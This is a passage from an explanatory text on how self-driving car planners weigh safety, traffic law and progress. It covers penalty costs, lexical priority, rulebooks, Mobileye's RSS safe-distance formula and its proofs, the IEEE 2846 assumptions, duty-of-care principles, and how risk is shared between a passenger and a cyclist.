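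3. If the designer has made both lane lines fixed limits, the planner discards both ways of passing. The car stops and cannot continue. Together with the obstacle, it now forms a larger obstacle for everyone behind.
4. If the designer has made the lines costs, and has set a low cost for the left line because the road is a passing zone, the car moves out and passes. The ban on collisions is still a fixed limit, so the car does this only when no traffic is coming.
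5. Where the car cannot see far enough to pass safely, the designer can keep the cost of the left line high, however much the passenger wants to move, and let the car use the shoulder. It might do so at speed, or only after stopping and finding no other way on.

Whether the car gets past depends on how the designer wrote the lane lines into the planner. The designer cannot determine from the simulation how high the cost of crossing a line should be, and Gerdes and Thornton leave that question to further work.

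### Soft constraints and the price of waiting

Fixed limits can conflict. Suppose a crate falls onto the road too close for the car to stop, with a double line on the left and a wall on the right. Every path breaks either the limit on collisions or the limit on crossing the line. The planner's mathematical problem then has no solution, even though the car must still take one of these paths.

Engineers usually deal with this by using a soft constraint. The limit normally holds, but when no movement satisfies every limit, a very high cost takes its place. In the mathematics, a "slack variable" s measures how far the car breaks the limit, and the planner minimises

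ordinary costs + M · s

If the penalty M is large enough, s stays at zero whenever some movement respects every limit. When none does, the car breaks the limits as little as it can. The designer can rank the limits by giving each its own M, with the largest for hitting pedestrians and a much smaller one for crossing lines. The car then crosses the double line to avoid the crate.

However, a car stuck behind a parked truck will stay in its lane if the penalty for leaving it is very high. Stopping there breaks no limit, so the problem has a solution. The car will pass only if the penalty is low enough for the delay to outweigh it.

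Suppose, with invented numbers, that the truck will stay there for 600 seconds, the oncoming lane is empty, and each second of waiting adds a 1-point penalty.

| Penalty for crossing the line | Cost of waiting for the truck to leave | What the car does | Longest wait it would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 points | 600 points | Crosses at once | 100 seconds |
| 10,000 points | 600 points | Waits ten minutes | About 2 hours 47 minutes |

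Dividing the penalty by the cost of each second of delay gives the longest time the car will wait before breaking the rule. The penalty therefore sets a waiting limit, even if the designer thinks of it as a measure of respect for traffic law.

The table assumes that the planner has a forecast of when the truck will leave. A planner that plans only eight seconds ahead would compare 8 points for waiting with 100 for crossing, and would repeat that comparison for as long as the truck stayed, so it would never cross, even with the lower penalty. The designer would have to increase the penalty per second as the wait grows, or have another part of the software mark the lane as blocked after a set time.

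The designer also has to decide whose delay to count. If twenty cars are queuing behind and each second of delay to each of them also adds 1 point, the penalty for waiting is 21 points a second, or 12,600 for the ten minutes. The car would then cross the line despite the 10,000-point penalty for crossing.

Very large penalties make costs behave like a ranking of the rules. *Lexicographic Descent* (2024) describes a method in which a single number, k, controls the relative weights. For any two options, a large enough k prevents a gain on a less important rule from making up for a loss on a more important one.

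### Strict priority and small probabilities

Taken to its extreme, that method gives strict priority, in which no gain in a lower goal can justify any loss in a higher one. Philosophers call this lexical priority because it works like the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. If safety comes first, traffic law second and progress third, the planner uses progress to choose between two movements only when they are equally safe and comply equally with the law.

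When safety means the probability of a collision, strict priority for safety almost never lets progress affect the decision, because every movement carries some risk and hardly any two carry exactly the same risk. Suppose that staying behind the truck carries a 1 in 10 million chance of a bump from behind, and passing it carries a 2 in 10 million chance of an equally severe collision. Strict priority keeps the car behind the truck, however long the delay, to avoid an extra 1 in 10 million chance of a collision. If the two figures were reversed, the car would pass at once, but only because passing would be safer.

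Philosophers have raised the same difficulty for absolute moral rules. In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) argues that theories with strict priorities risk becoming irrelevant, absurdly demanding or paradoxical. If a ban on killing applies only when a death is certain, it is irrelevant to nearly every decision, because deaths are seldom certain in advance. But if it applies whenever the probability of a death is above zero, it is as demanding as the no-risk rule.

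The paradox comes from putting a threshold somewhere in between. Suppose a rule forbids a car from taking a risk above 1 in a million, and passing each of two parked vans ahead carries a risk of 0.6 in a million. The rule allows the car to pass either van but not both, because passing both carries a risk of 1.2 in a million.

Frank Jackson and Michael Smith (not the Smith of the normic account) made a similar argument in 2006. They imagined a skier who is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and who can be stopped only by being shot. An absolutist may hold that shooting the skier is permissible if the skier means to kill, but wrong if the skier is innocent, however many people die. An absolutist who thinks the skier is probably guilty must then decide how confident to be before shooting. If there are two skiers on separate slopes, the absolutist may be confident enough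 to shoot each one, even though the chance that at least one of them is innocent is too high.

One reply is to apply the threshold to whole plans. The combined risk of passing both vans exceeds the threshold, so the car should not set out to pass both. But once it has safely passed the first van, only the risk of passing the second remains, and that is below the threshold. The car can therefore complete, one step at a time, a plan that the rule forbade at the start. Whoever sets the threshold has to decide how much driving it covers, as with the choice between a single trip and a fleet's year of driving.

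*Moral priorities under risk* (2020) defends strict priorities more generally, arguing that they can give satisfactory guidance in risky situations. Lee-Stronach, in *Morality, Uncertainty*, distinguishes several kinds of non-consequentialist theory that the debate had conflated, and proves possibility and impossibility results about them, so an objection that defeats one kind may not apply to another. The paradox also matters less to a designer than to a moral theorist. The designer needs only a workable standard that people can test and revise, and does not have to explain, as the theorist does, why wrongness begins at one probability and not at a slightly lower one.

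### Ranking rules in a rulebook

Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), at the Aptiv-owned self-driving company nuTonomy, developed a way to order rules without giving every rule its own rank. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* defines a rule as a score for how badly an outcome breaks a requirement, with zero for full compliance. The score for a speed limit might be the number of seconds the car spends above it, and the score for harm to people might be the energy a crash transfers to their bodies. The method rules out no option as infeasible, so it still identifies the least bad one when every option is terrible.

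A rulebook is a set of such rules in a preorder, which means that one rule may outrank another, share its rank, or have no defined relation to it. Movement x is at least as good as movement y if, for every rule that x breaks more badly than y, x breaks some higher-ranked rule less badly. If the rules form a single ranking with no ties, this is strict priority. Designers can merge rules of equal rank into a weighted sum, so a rulebook can also contain costs.

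Censi and colleagues apply the method to a blocked lane with four possible movements.

| Movement | Blocked? | Crosses the lane line? | Too close to the obstacle? | Path length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a. Stop behind the obstacle | Yes | No | Yes | Shortest |
| b. Squeeze past within the lane | No | No | Yes | Second shortest |
| c. Cross the line and pass | No | Yes | No | Second longest |
| d. Cross the line by a longer path | No | Yes | No | Longest |

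They rank the rule against being blocked highest and path length lowest. Lane keeping and clearance from the obstacle come in between, with neither ranked above the other. Stopping is therefore the worst of the four movements, and c is better than d because it is shorter, but the rulebook does not settle the choice between b and c. The car squeezes past if the designer ranks lane keeping above clearance, and crosses the line if the ranking is reversed. The planner for nuTonomy's research car, a Renault Zoe, produced the corresponding paths in tests.

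Progress ranks high in this example because being stuck and being slow fall under different rules. In the company's sketch of a complete rulebook for a robotaxi, progress goals rank near the bottom with comfort, and human safety is at the top. The four-rule version also doesn't account for time. If there is no room to squeeze past, the car crosses the line at once, even if the truck driver is climbing back into the cab. If the designer ranks lane keeping above not being blocked, the car waits for as long as the truck stays. To make it wait 100 seconds and then pass, the designer would have to write the 100 seconds into the definition of "blocked".

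Ranking blame above severity can make a crash worse. In another test, the engineers made the planner suddenly register two vehicles about 12 metres ahead while the car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second. When all collisions counted alike, the car swerved into one of the vehicles because that path left more room to brake and so reduced the speed of impact. When the engineers gave priority to avoiding collisions that would be the car's own fault, it stayed in its lane and hit a vehicle driving against the traffic. The company would have a better legal defence, but the people in both vehicles would suffer a harder impact.

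In 2019 nuTonomy's production software used about 15 rules. The engineers estimated that covering Massachusetts or Singapore completely would take about 200, including rare ones such as not scaring farm animals. They wanted national or global regulations, set after public debate, to rank the rules about safety and liability so that engineers would not have to.

*ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for testing driving software, includes a rule for progress towards the destination. It offers its rankings of rules only as baselines, because different driving contexts call for different priorities. It also includes an algorithm that swaps the positions of groups of rules to make the ranking fit people's stated preferences between trajectories as closely as possible. Learning such preferences accurately remains difficult.

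### Rulebooks with risk thresholds

The original rulebooks compare outcomes whose details are already known, but a planner has to choose before it can tell whether a pedestrian will step out. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, therefore gives each rule a measure of risk and a threshold:

excess risk = max(risk − threshold, 0)

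All movements at or below the threshold score zero on that rule, so the choice between them depends on lower-ranked rules. Progress can then affect the choice even though no movement is free of risk.

In Wongpiromsarn's example, a car is travelling at 15 metres per second towards a group of people on the pavement 25 metres ahead. There is a small chance that one of them will step into the road, and slowing down raises that chance because they may think the car is giving way. The score for a collision is the square of the car's speed on impact.

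| Movement | Chance that someone steps out | Score if someone does | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 0.1% | 225 | 0.225 |
| Slow gently | 1% | 175 | 1.75 |
| Brake hard to a stop | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| Keep speed but move 1 metre out of the lane | 0.1% | 0 | 0 |

Slowing gently has almost eight times the expected score of keeping speed, even though it looks cautious. If the designer accepts a collision probability of up to 0.1 per cent, the car keeps its speed, because this breaks no other rule. With a stricter limit, it must brake hard or move over, depending on whether the lane rule tolerates a deviation of 1 metre. If the designer judges each movement by its worst case and tolerates no collision score above zero, the car again cannot keep its speed, however unlikely it is that anyone steps out.

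The probabilities are only illustrative. A car that accepted a 0.1 per cent chance of hitting someone at 54 kilometres per hour whenever it passed a group of pedestrians would be intolerable on a real street.

A threshold also makes all risks below it count equally. The car could choose a movement with 90% of the permitted risk over one with 1% of it to save one second. Wongpiromsarn considers this a strength because it stops the planner from further reducing a risk that is already acceptable. A designer who disagrees could keep the threshold but weigh the collision risks below it against delay.

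If no movement meets the threshold, the planner returns to strict priority. In a sequel about merging onto a highway, *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026), the planner minimises excess collision risk before it considers comfort or the distance to other vehicles. A threshold set too low could therefore leave the car waiting at the end of the ramp in heavy traffic.

### Breaking traffic law to make progress

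A rule that lets a car cross a double line to avoid a crash is fairly easy to defend. A rule that lets it cross because a truck is in the way is harder to defend, since the car could obey the law by waiting.

Gerdes and Thornton point out that drivers already treat many traffic laws as costs. They roll through stop signs, drive a little above the speed limit and cross double yellow lines to pass double-parked vehicles. Google's early self-driving cars had trouble at four-way stops because they waited for other cars to stop completely. Google also programmed its cars to exceed the speed limit where that was safer. Gerdes and Thornton suggest treating collision avoidance as a fixed limit and traffic laws as costs, at least while automated cars share the road with human drivers.

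Some apparent conflicts between law and progress are really conflicts between law and safety. Wongpiromsarn gives the example of a highway with a 65-mile-per-hour limit where most people drive at 80. Obeying the limit and keeping up with traffic may each raise the risk of a crash.

For *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 experts online about a case that mainly concerns the car's progress. Twelve were from universities and six from industry, mostly in the Netherlands, the United States and Britain. Each watched a video of an automated car taking a passenger to an important meeting. The car comes up behind a cyclist travelling at half its speed on a road with a solid double yellow line. No safe passing zone is in sight, but the opposite lane is empty.

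The interviewers asked what the people and vehicles would do next, and why. They did not ask directly what the car should do, but many experts volunteered a view. Only one, the sole specialist in law, said the car should stay behind the cyclist. Several said it should overtake, because following would hold up traffic, annoy the passenger and put pressure on the cyclist. Others expected the car to obey the line and the person inside to take over and pass the cyclist, which is not an option in a robotaxi. One expert remarked that prioritizing zero risk could mean not moving at all.

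The researchers drew three guidelines from the interviews. Safety always comes first. When strict obedience to the law conflicts with comfort, efficiency or environmental quality, the car should act pragmatically, as long as it fully maintains safety. The car should obey the law by default, but carefully limited exceptions can be justified. Because the study covered so few experts and only one scenario, it is better evidence of the reasons people give than of how many hold each view.

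The condition that the car "fully maintains" safety does not resolve the main difficulty, because overtaking is almost never exactly as safe as staying behind. Read strictly, the condition would keep the car behind the cyclist indefinitely. The guideline needs a risk threshold to be usable, and the researchers do not supply one.

The oncoming lane can also look empty when passing is unsafe. Suppose the automated car travels at 12 metres per second and the cyclist at 6, and the car has to gain 30 metres on the cyclist to complete the pass. That takes five seconds, during which the automated car covers 60 metres and an oncoming car at 15 metres per second covers 75, so the pass requires at least 135 metres of clear road ahead. If a bend hides everything beyond 100 metres, the automated car cannot see far enough to pass safely, and the double line may be there for that reason. A planner that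 treats the line only as a penalty for breaking the law would ignore this safety information.

The planner may also treat a deliberate blockage as an ordinary obstacle. Maxwell (2026), in *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF*, reports that a Waymo was filmed in November 2026 trying to get around highway patrol cars on an interstate in San Francisco. Whatever the cause in that case, a planner that counts a blocked lane only as a delay would treat police holding back traffic the same as a double-parked truck.

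A company that sets a low penalty for crossing a double line sets it for its whole fleet, which is a reason to write exceptions into the law. One of the experts said that British drivers may cross the line to overtake a cyclist travelling below 10 miles per hour. An exception like that lets a car pass legally, and lawmakers rather than the company decide when cars may cross.

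## Reasonable care and the safe-distance formula

A planner that weighs delay against risk, or compares a risk with a threshold, has to estimate how likely other road users are to do something dangerous. Mobileye's engineers designed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) to work without these probabilities. Its aim is that the car never causes a crash, rather than that it is never in one. RSS requires the car to be ready for the worst that others might reasonably do, but not for unreasonable behavior.

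Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, begin by rejecting absolute safety as a goal, using an engineering version of the paralysis problem. They call an action absolutely safe if no crash can ever follow it. A car surrounded by others in the middle lane of a highway has no such action, because it cannot escape if they close in. Forbidding the car to get into that position would amount to "staying in the parking lot", because any highway with more than two lanes will lead to it.

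Although no designer can guarantee that a car will never crash, a designer could still aim for a low probability of a crash. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reply that testing could not confirm that the probability was low enough. They think the public will accept at most one fatal accident per billion hours from machines, a thousandth of their estimate for human drivers. At 30 miles per hour, a billion hours of testing comes to 30 billion miles, and engineers would have to repeat it after every change to the planning software. A rule that they can prove correct mathematically avoids this, at least for the planning stage.

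### A reading of care that lets cars move

Tort law requires people to take reasonable care when they do something that could harm others. It does not require a driver to prepare for everything that is physically possible. RSS turns this duty into mathematics, and its designers set three aims. The mathematical version should be sound, meaning that it agrees with how people understand the duty and, ideally, that no crashes would happen if everyone followed it. It should be useful, so that the car drives with some agility and does not block traffic or confuse other drivers. Engineers should also be able to verify it efficiently, without tracing every small action into the distant future to see whether it ends in a crash.

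The designers start from five common-sense rules:

1. Do not run into the car ahead.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Treat right of way as something that others give, never as something to take.
4. Take care where the view is limited.
5. Avoid a crash whenever that is possible without causing another.

Under the third rule, a car with a green light must still brake for one that is stuck in the junction, if it has room to stop. The Autoware car that did not give up its priority in the Michigan roundabout would have broken this rule whenever it had room to stop. The fourth rule covers situations such as a side road hidden by a building. A car that had to allow for a hidden vehicle travelling at any speed could never pull out. Under RSS, it may therefore assume a reasonable top speed for the hidden vehicle, and must approach slowly enough to be safe if one appears at that speed.

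Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also give an example of a valid but useless interpretation of careful driving, in which a car never affects any other road user. Such a car could change lanes only into a gap so large that nobody else had to adjust. In busy traffic that gap may never come, and the car would hold up its own lane while it waited. RSS instead lets a car make a driver behind slow down if that driver has enough room to do so.

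### The safe following distance

"Enough room" needs a number. For two cars travelling in the same direction in one lane, RSS defines the smallest safe gap as

d = v_r · ρ + ½ · a · ρ² + (v_r + a · ρ)² / (2 · b_min) − v_f² / (2 · b_max)

or zero if the result is negative. The symbols mean:

- d is the distance from the front of the rear car to the back of the lead car.
- v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear car and the lead car.
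- ρ (rho) is the rear car's response time.
- a is the hardest the rear car might accelerate during that time.
- b_min is the weakest braking that the rear car will apply afterwards.
- b_max is the hardest braking that the rear car expects from the lead car.

The formula describes a worst case in which the lead car brakes as hard as it reasonably could. The first two terms give the distance the rear car travels before it responds, assuming it is speeding up. The third gives the distance it then travels while braking at its minimum rate until it stops. The formula subtracts the last term, the lead car's stopping distance, because the lead car moves forward while it brakes.

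Suppose, for example, that both cars travel at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres per hour), the response time is 0.5 seconds, the acceleration is 2 metres per second squared, and the braking rates are 4 for the rear car and 8 for the lead car. The first three terms are 10, 0.25 and 55.1 metres, and subtracting the fourth, 25 metres, gives a safe gap of about 40 metres. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) cites the same acceleration and braking values as an example but with a response time of 0.3 seconds, which would shorten the gap to 34 metres.

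If each car is 5 metres long and keeps exactly the safe gap, the formula also fixes how many cars a lane can carry.

| Change to the illustrative values | Safe gap | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 m | 1,590 |
| Lead car might brake at 10 m/s² | 45 m | 1,430 |
| Lead car might stop instantly | 65 m | 1,020 |
| Rear car takes 1 second to respond | 57 m | 1,170 |
| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² or more | 22 m | 2,670 |

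Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say the parameters control a trade-off between soundness and usefulness. If the parameters allow for harder braking by the car in front, fewer real events will fall outside the assumptions, but the car behind must keep a longer gap. If they allow for unlimited braking, it must treat every car ahead as stationary, and the lane loses more than a third of its capacity. Hasuo's example of an event that a car may ignore is a comet hitting the lead car and stopping it instantly.

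The rear car's braking matters even more. A company that programs its cars to brake at 6 instead of 4 metres per second squared nearly halves the gap, but the stops are rougher and the driver behind has less time to react. Mobileye's engineers seem to assume firm braking. They reject one assumption about hidden obstacles because it would require a gap of 45 metres at 30 metres per second, which they consider too long for normal highway driving. Yet at that speed their own formula requires 79 metres with the illustrative values, and 28 if the rear car brakes at 7 metres per second squared.

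The formula also shows how far RSS improves on the useless reading of care, under which a car must never make anyone slow down. Suppose a parked car pulls out into traffic moving at 20 metres per second and accelerates at 2 metres per second squared. It needs ten seconds to reach the speed of the traffic and covers 100 metres in that time, while an approaching car covers 200. Under the useless reading, it has to wait until the nearest approaching car is at least 100 metres back, but under RSS 65 metres is enough.

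But a car already moving at the speed of the lane it wants to join needs a gap of 85 metres, with 40 in front, 40 behind and 5 for the car itself. If every car in that lane keeps the minimum gap of 40 metres, it has to wait for somebody to make room. It could fit into a far smaller gap if the other drivers held their speed. With cautious parameters, then, RSS can block the lane changes its designers wanted to allow.

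### The proper response and the proof

Under RSS, a situation is dangerous when the gap is shorter than the safe distance. The rear car must then make the "proper response". During the response time it may do anything except accelerate harder than the assumed limit. After that it must brake at the minimum rate or harder until the gap is safe again. If it stops while the situation is still dangerous, it must not start again until the danger has passed. The lead car may keep driving normally but must not brake harder than the assumed maximum.

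The proof that the rear car never hits the lead car works by induction, which means showing that if the rear car is safe at one moment in a sequence, it will reach the next safely.

1. The car sets off only when the gap is safe, so the sequence begins without danger.
2. As long as the gap stays safe there can be no crash, because the gap has to become too short before it can shrink to nothing.
3. At the moment when the gap becomes too short, it is still just long enough for the worst case in the formula. If the car now makes the proper response, either the gap becomes safe again or the car stops without a crash.
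4. If the gap becomes safe again, the car is back at the second step. If the car has stopped, it waits until the gap is safe, which takes it back to the first.

The clause about a stopped car is needed because a car at a standstill has finished braking, and could otherwise creep forward, stop and creep forward again until it touched the car in front. With the illustrative values, the safe gap between two stationary cars is only 38 centimetres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues allow for a standing person to move half a metre before stopping, so near pedestrians a car would need nearly a metre of clear space ahead before it could set off. In a crowd, people could keep it waiting indefinitely. This is a form of the freezing robot problem, in which a robot among people stops because every movement is too risky under its safety rule.

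The car makes this calculation separately for each vehicle around it and applies the strictest result. This works because the proper response never requires a car to speed up. If a car had to accelerate away from a tailgater, it might have to brake for another vehicle at the same time, and the simple proof would fail. The designers add similar definitions for sideways movement, junctions and hidden road users, and prove that no crashes would occur if everyone followed the rules.

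Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, checked part of this reasoning with a theorem prover, a program that accepts a proof only if every step is valid. They confirmed that the following distance prevents collisions, as does the distance for two cars approaching head-on. They also proved that both distances are the smallest possible under the stated assumptions, so if the cars start any closer, some behaviour that the rules permit ends in a crash. They left sideways movement for later work because their proofs for forward movement do not carry over directly to a car that can drift left and then right without stopping in between.

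A proof about two cars in one lane does not cover a whole trip. Hasuo points out that each type of situation needs its own rule and proof, and that there are a huge number of such situations. The software in a modern car is also too complex for anyone to prove that it always follows the rules. Hasuo suggests letting the complex planner drive while a simple monitor checks the safe distances. When the car is about to violate a safe distance, the monitor hands control to a basic program that makes the proper response, then returns control to the planner once the gap is safe. Engineers then need to prove only that the monitor and the basic program are correct, and only for the situations they have covered.

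None of this obliges a car to make progress. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, translated parts of RSS into a formal logic of obligation and permission. They added a sixth rule for lane changes, which says that a car need not wait for a perfect gap. They found that this rule is only a permission, so a car can wait all day without breaking it or any other rule. They also noticed that four cars at a junction could all obey the third rule by not moving, so they added a duty on the group to let one through. In Mobileye's design, a separate score for speed, comfort and following the route gives the car a reason to move, much as the costs do in Gerdes and Thornton's planner.

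### Who decides what is reasonable

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the parameters, because those values determine what every driver may assume about the others. The main agreed text so far is IEEE 2846-2022, a standard from the engineering association IEEE. It sets a minimum list of assumptions about other road users that developers must consider when they build a safety model such as RSS. IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022) gives the example of a pedestrian at the roadside. A driver could suppose that the pedestrian might leap into the road at any moment, or could consider what is reasonably foreseeable from experience.

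Industry had a large part in writing the IEEE standard. Jack Weast of Intel, which then owned Mobileye, chaired the group for more than two years, and the RSS paper acknowledges his help with the text. By June 2022, Francesca Favaro of Waymo was acting chair and Kevin Gay of Uber was secretary (IEEE, 2022). These people know the problem well, but their employers gain if the law accepts assumptions that keep cars moving.

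The list leaves developers a lot of freedom. A companion document, IEEE 3321-2024, describes ways to find and validate a value for each assumption in a given setting. One company could therefore assume that a lead car may brake at up to 6 metres per second squared, and another could assume 10. With the other illustrative values unchanged, the first company's cars would keep a gap of 32 metres and the second's 45. The working group's page, IEEE's *WG*, lists an amendment to the standard, 2846a-2025, as awaiting publication. Both versions exclude errors of perception and prediction, and neither guarantees that the whole vehicle is safe.

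### Avoiding blame and avoiding harm

A car can follow RSS and still hit someone a more careful car would have avoided. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a pedestrian waiting at a crossing on a red signal while a car approaches on green. The car may assume the pedestrian will stay on the pavement, so it need not slow down. If the pedestrian steps out too late for the car to stop, the car is not responsible under RSS.

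Suppose the pedestrian steps out 15 metres ahead, and the car responds in half a second and brakes at 8 metres per second squared. From 50 kilometres per hour it needs 19 metres to stop, so it hits the pedestrian at about 29 kilometres per hour. From 30 kilometres per hour it would stop in less than 9 metres. Under RSS, the car is not to blame in either case. RSS does give pedestrians priority on a typical residential street, where cars must be ready for them. At this crossing, a designer can still choose the slower approach, but the reason has to be something other than avoiding blame under RSS.

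The fifth rule narrows the difference but does not remove it. It applies once a situation has become dangerous and the other party has failed to respond properly. The car predicts that the other party will carry on as before, and looks for a combination of braking and steering that avoids the crash and ends the danger. If the car can do this without breaching its duties to everyone else, it must. Goodall's car at the traffic signal, with a truck approaching from behind, would have to roll forward if that would prevent the collision and there were enough space ahead.

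The fifth rule has gaps, however. It does not require the car at the crossing to slow down in advance, because nothing dangerous has happened yet. It also covers only manoeuvres that would avoid the crash altogether, so it does not require a car to roll forward when that would only reduce an injury from a broken neck to a bruised one. The designers limited the rule on purpose, because a duty to prevent every crash that others might cause would force cars to drive very slowly.

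Shea-Blymyer and Abbas raise a different objection. Because an RSS car considers only its own distance from each neighbour, it ignores crashes between other people. A driver who keeps braking for no reason may cause the car behind to brake too, and a third car to hit the second. In their logic, choosing not to refrain from something is the same as doing it, so a car that is permitted to ignore such crashes is also permitted to help cause them. Mobileye's engineers could correctly answer that the crash would not have happened if the third driver had kept a safe distance, but many drivers follow too closely, and an autonomous vehicle can see them.

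Under RSS, sometimes nobody is to blame for a collision. For example, a car may be following another at a safe distance when the lead car swerves at the last moment around a stationary vehicle. The following car, with traffic on both sides, hits the stationary vehicle and injures the person inside. The following car was entitled to assume that the lead car had kept a safe distance from whatever was ahead. The lead car had not, but it was not in the collision, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues find it unclear whether it can be held responsible.

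### When assumptions or sensors fail

If the lead car brakes harder than assumed, the proof no longer applies, but the cars may still avoid a crash. For example, with the 40-metre gap at 20 metres per second, the lead car might brake at 10 metres per second squared instead of 8. If the rear car responds as badly as the formula allows, it hits the lead car at about 6 metres per second. If it holds its speed while it responds and then brakes at 8, it stops after 35 metres, which would avoid a crash even if the lead car had stopped instantly. Much of the protection comes from assuming that the rear car will brake gently, so a company that uses firmer braking to shorten the gap loses some of that protection.

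Sensor errors are harder to handle, because the formula assumes that the measured positions and speeds are correct. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues distinguish a miss, in which the system mistakes a dangerous situation for a safe one, from a ghost, which is the opposite error. A ghost can make a car brake hard for no reason on a fast road, risking a collision with a car close behind. A system tuned to avoid every miss will tend to produce more ghosts, so caution in perception can also create danger.

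Their remedy is to use three separate sensing systems and go with the majority. If each makes a dangerous miss with probability p per hour, and likewise a dangerous ghost, the chance that the majority makes either mistake is at most

6 · c · p²

where c measures how much more often two systems fail together than they would by chance. With fully independent failures, c is 1. If p is one in 100,000, the limit is then 0.6 mistakes per billion hours, which meets the designers' target, and they need only about 100,000 hours of recorded driving to test each system. But if heavy rain, say, makes two systems fail together a hundred times as often as chance would, the limit rises to 60 per billion. The designers argue that cameras, radar and laser sensors fail in different ways, which is plausible. Yet 100,000 hours of recordings would contain very few joint failures, so the tests could not show much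 about c. The problem of proving that something is extremely rare, which RSS removes from planning, returns here.

### Letting the law settle it

Engineers at Ford and Chris Gerdes of Stanford agree with Mobileye that the duty of care should govern the car, but they look for its content in existing law. D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues (2022), in *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe traffic codes, court rulings and jury instructions as a social contract that already balances safety against mobility. They draw four principles from it:

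1. The car keeps its duty of care to every road user, and never breaches its duty to one person to resolve a conflict with another.
2. It breaks a traffic rule only to avoid or lessen an imminent collision, when no lawful option would work, obedience would lead to greater harm and nobody else's safety suffers.
3. Otherwise it obeys every explicit traffic rule.
4. Where a rule calls for judgement, it chooses movements that help it or others to make progress, as long as the risk is not unreasonable.

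The second principle follows the legal defence of necessity, which excuses breaking a law when there was no other reasonable way to prevent a greater and immediate harm. A Californian judge wrote that the law does not expect a citizen to "bleed to death at the altar of the Vehicle Code".

The fourth principle makes usefulness part of the car's instructions, whereas RSS only permits the car to make progress. If the traffic code lets drivers cross into the opposite lane to get around an obstruction, the designer may count a double-parked van as an obstruction, and the car can pass when the way is clear. The third principle is stricter than Gerdes's earlier suggestion, with Thornton, that cars should weigh traffic laws against other goals while they share the road with human drivers. In Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023), Gerdes says there is no legal basis for speeding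 just because others do. The car behind the slow cyclist would probably have to stay there, since the double-line rule is explicit and no collision is imminent. D'Amato and colleagues advise developers to take such a rule up with regulators if they think it hinders traffic without improving safety.

RSS has no explicit rule for choosing between unavoidable collisions, but the Stanford and Ford proposal does. If a cyclist swerves in front of an autonomous car, the car must do everything it physically can to avoid the cyclist, but it may not steer into an oncoming car whose driver has done nothing wrong. Gerdes argues that the conflict should stay with the person who created it. People who follow the rules could then trust that no autonomous car would sacrifice them for someone else, and the software would not have to predict injuries.

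Like Gerdes and Thornton's rules about collisions, the first principle ignores severity. Suppose a child runs into the road, and the car can miss the child only by scraping the side of an oncoming van at low speed. The principle forbids the scrape. Courts might well excuse it, because the necessity defence weighs the harm avoided against the harm caused. D'Amato and colleagues deliberately reduce that comparison to whether a collision occurs. Their answer is clear and practical to program, but it comes from their strict interpretation of existing law, which does not settle the case by itself.

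They also think that RSS is stricter than the law. Its following distance is considerably longer than the duty of care requires, and they warn that requiring too long a distance could prevent a car from taking evasive action. Suppose that the cyclist swerves out and the car could escape into the next lane, 25 metres ahead of another car at the same speed. With the illustrative values, RSS forbids this because the gap should be 40 metres, even though the driver behind could easily slow down. Florida law is also more lenient about rear-end crashes. It presumes that the rear driver was negligent, but the driver can rebut this by showing, for instance, that the car in front stopped unexpectedly. An RSS car has to be ready for the car in front to stop suddenly, up to the assumed limit on braking.

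A planner still needs a distance in metres, and the law rarely specifies one. The model traffic code for American states requires a gap that is "reasonable and prudent". Few traffic cases reach an appeal court, and each ruling binds only its own state. Gerdes (2023), in *How Duty of Care Defines Society's Top-Level Safety Requirement for Automated Vehicles*, accepts that engineers will have to translate reasonableness into their own terms, and that developers will have some freedom to differ. A human driver judges the gap on each road, and a jury reviews that judgement only if something goes wrong, but a company has to choose its number in advance for every car it runs and may not learn whether a court considers it reasonable until after a crash.

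## How much risk is acceptable, and to whom

Engineers have to estimate how likely a crash is and how much harm it could do before it happens. They multiply the two to get the risk, as in Goodall's formula, which gives a single total for everyone combined. The vehicle's planning software can also keep a separate total for each person, and the designer then has to decide how to distribute the risk as well as how much to allow.

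### Three rules for passing a cyclist

Suppose a robotaxi with one passenger is passing a cyclist on its right while a truck travels alongside on its left. It can keep to the centre of its lane, or move 30 or 60 centimetres to the left. Using invented figures, a collision with the cyclist has a severity of 10 for the cyclist, and one with the truck has a severity of 5 for the passenger. Harm to anyone else is small enough to leave out. The table gives the chance of each collision per 10 million passes, and that chance multiplied by the severity.

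| Position | Chance of hitting cyclist | Chance of hitting truck | Cyclist's risk | Passenger's risk | Total | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane centre | 6 | 3 | 60 | 15 | 75 | 45 |
| 30 cm left | 3 | 5 | 30 | 25 | 55 | 5 |
| 60 cm left | 1 | 8 | 10 | 40 | 50 | 30 |

A planner that minimises total risk moves the car 60 centimetres left, where the passenger bears four times the cyclist's risk. A planner that equalises their risks moves it only 30 centimetres. If the designer instead caps each person's risk at 60, all three positions are allowed, and the car can stay in the centre without steering. A cap of 35 allows only the 30-centimetre position, and a cap of 20 rules out all three.

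The car could also stay behind the cyclist. If this carries a risk of 1 for each person, minimising the total risk would keep the car there indefinitely. Equalising the risks would do the same, because the difference between them is zero. A cap of 35 or 60 permits both waiting and passing, so the choice can depend on the passenger's time.

*The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (Krügel and Uhl, 2024) describes a Google patent on a car's position within its lane. The car could reduce its own risk by keeping further from a large truck on one side, even if that brought it closer to a small car on the other. This would put the people in the small car in more danger without their consent.

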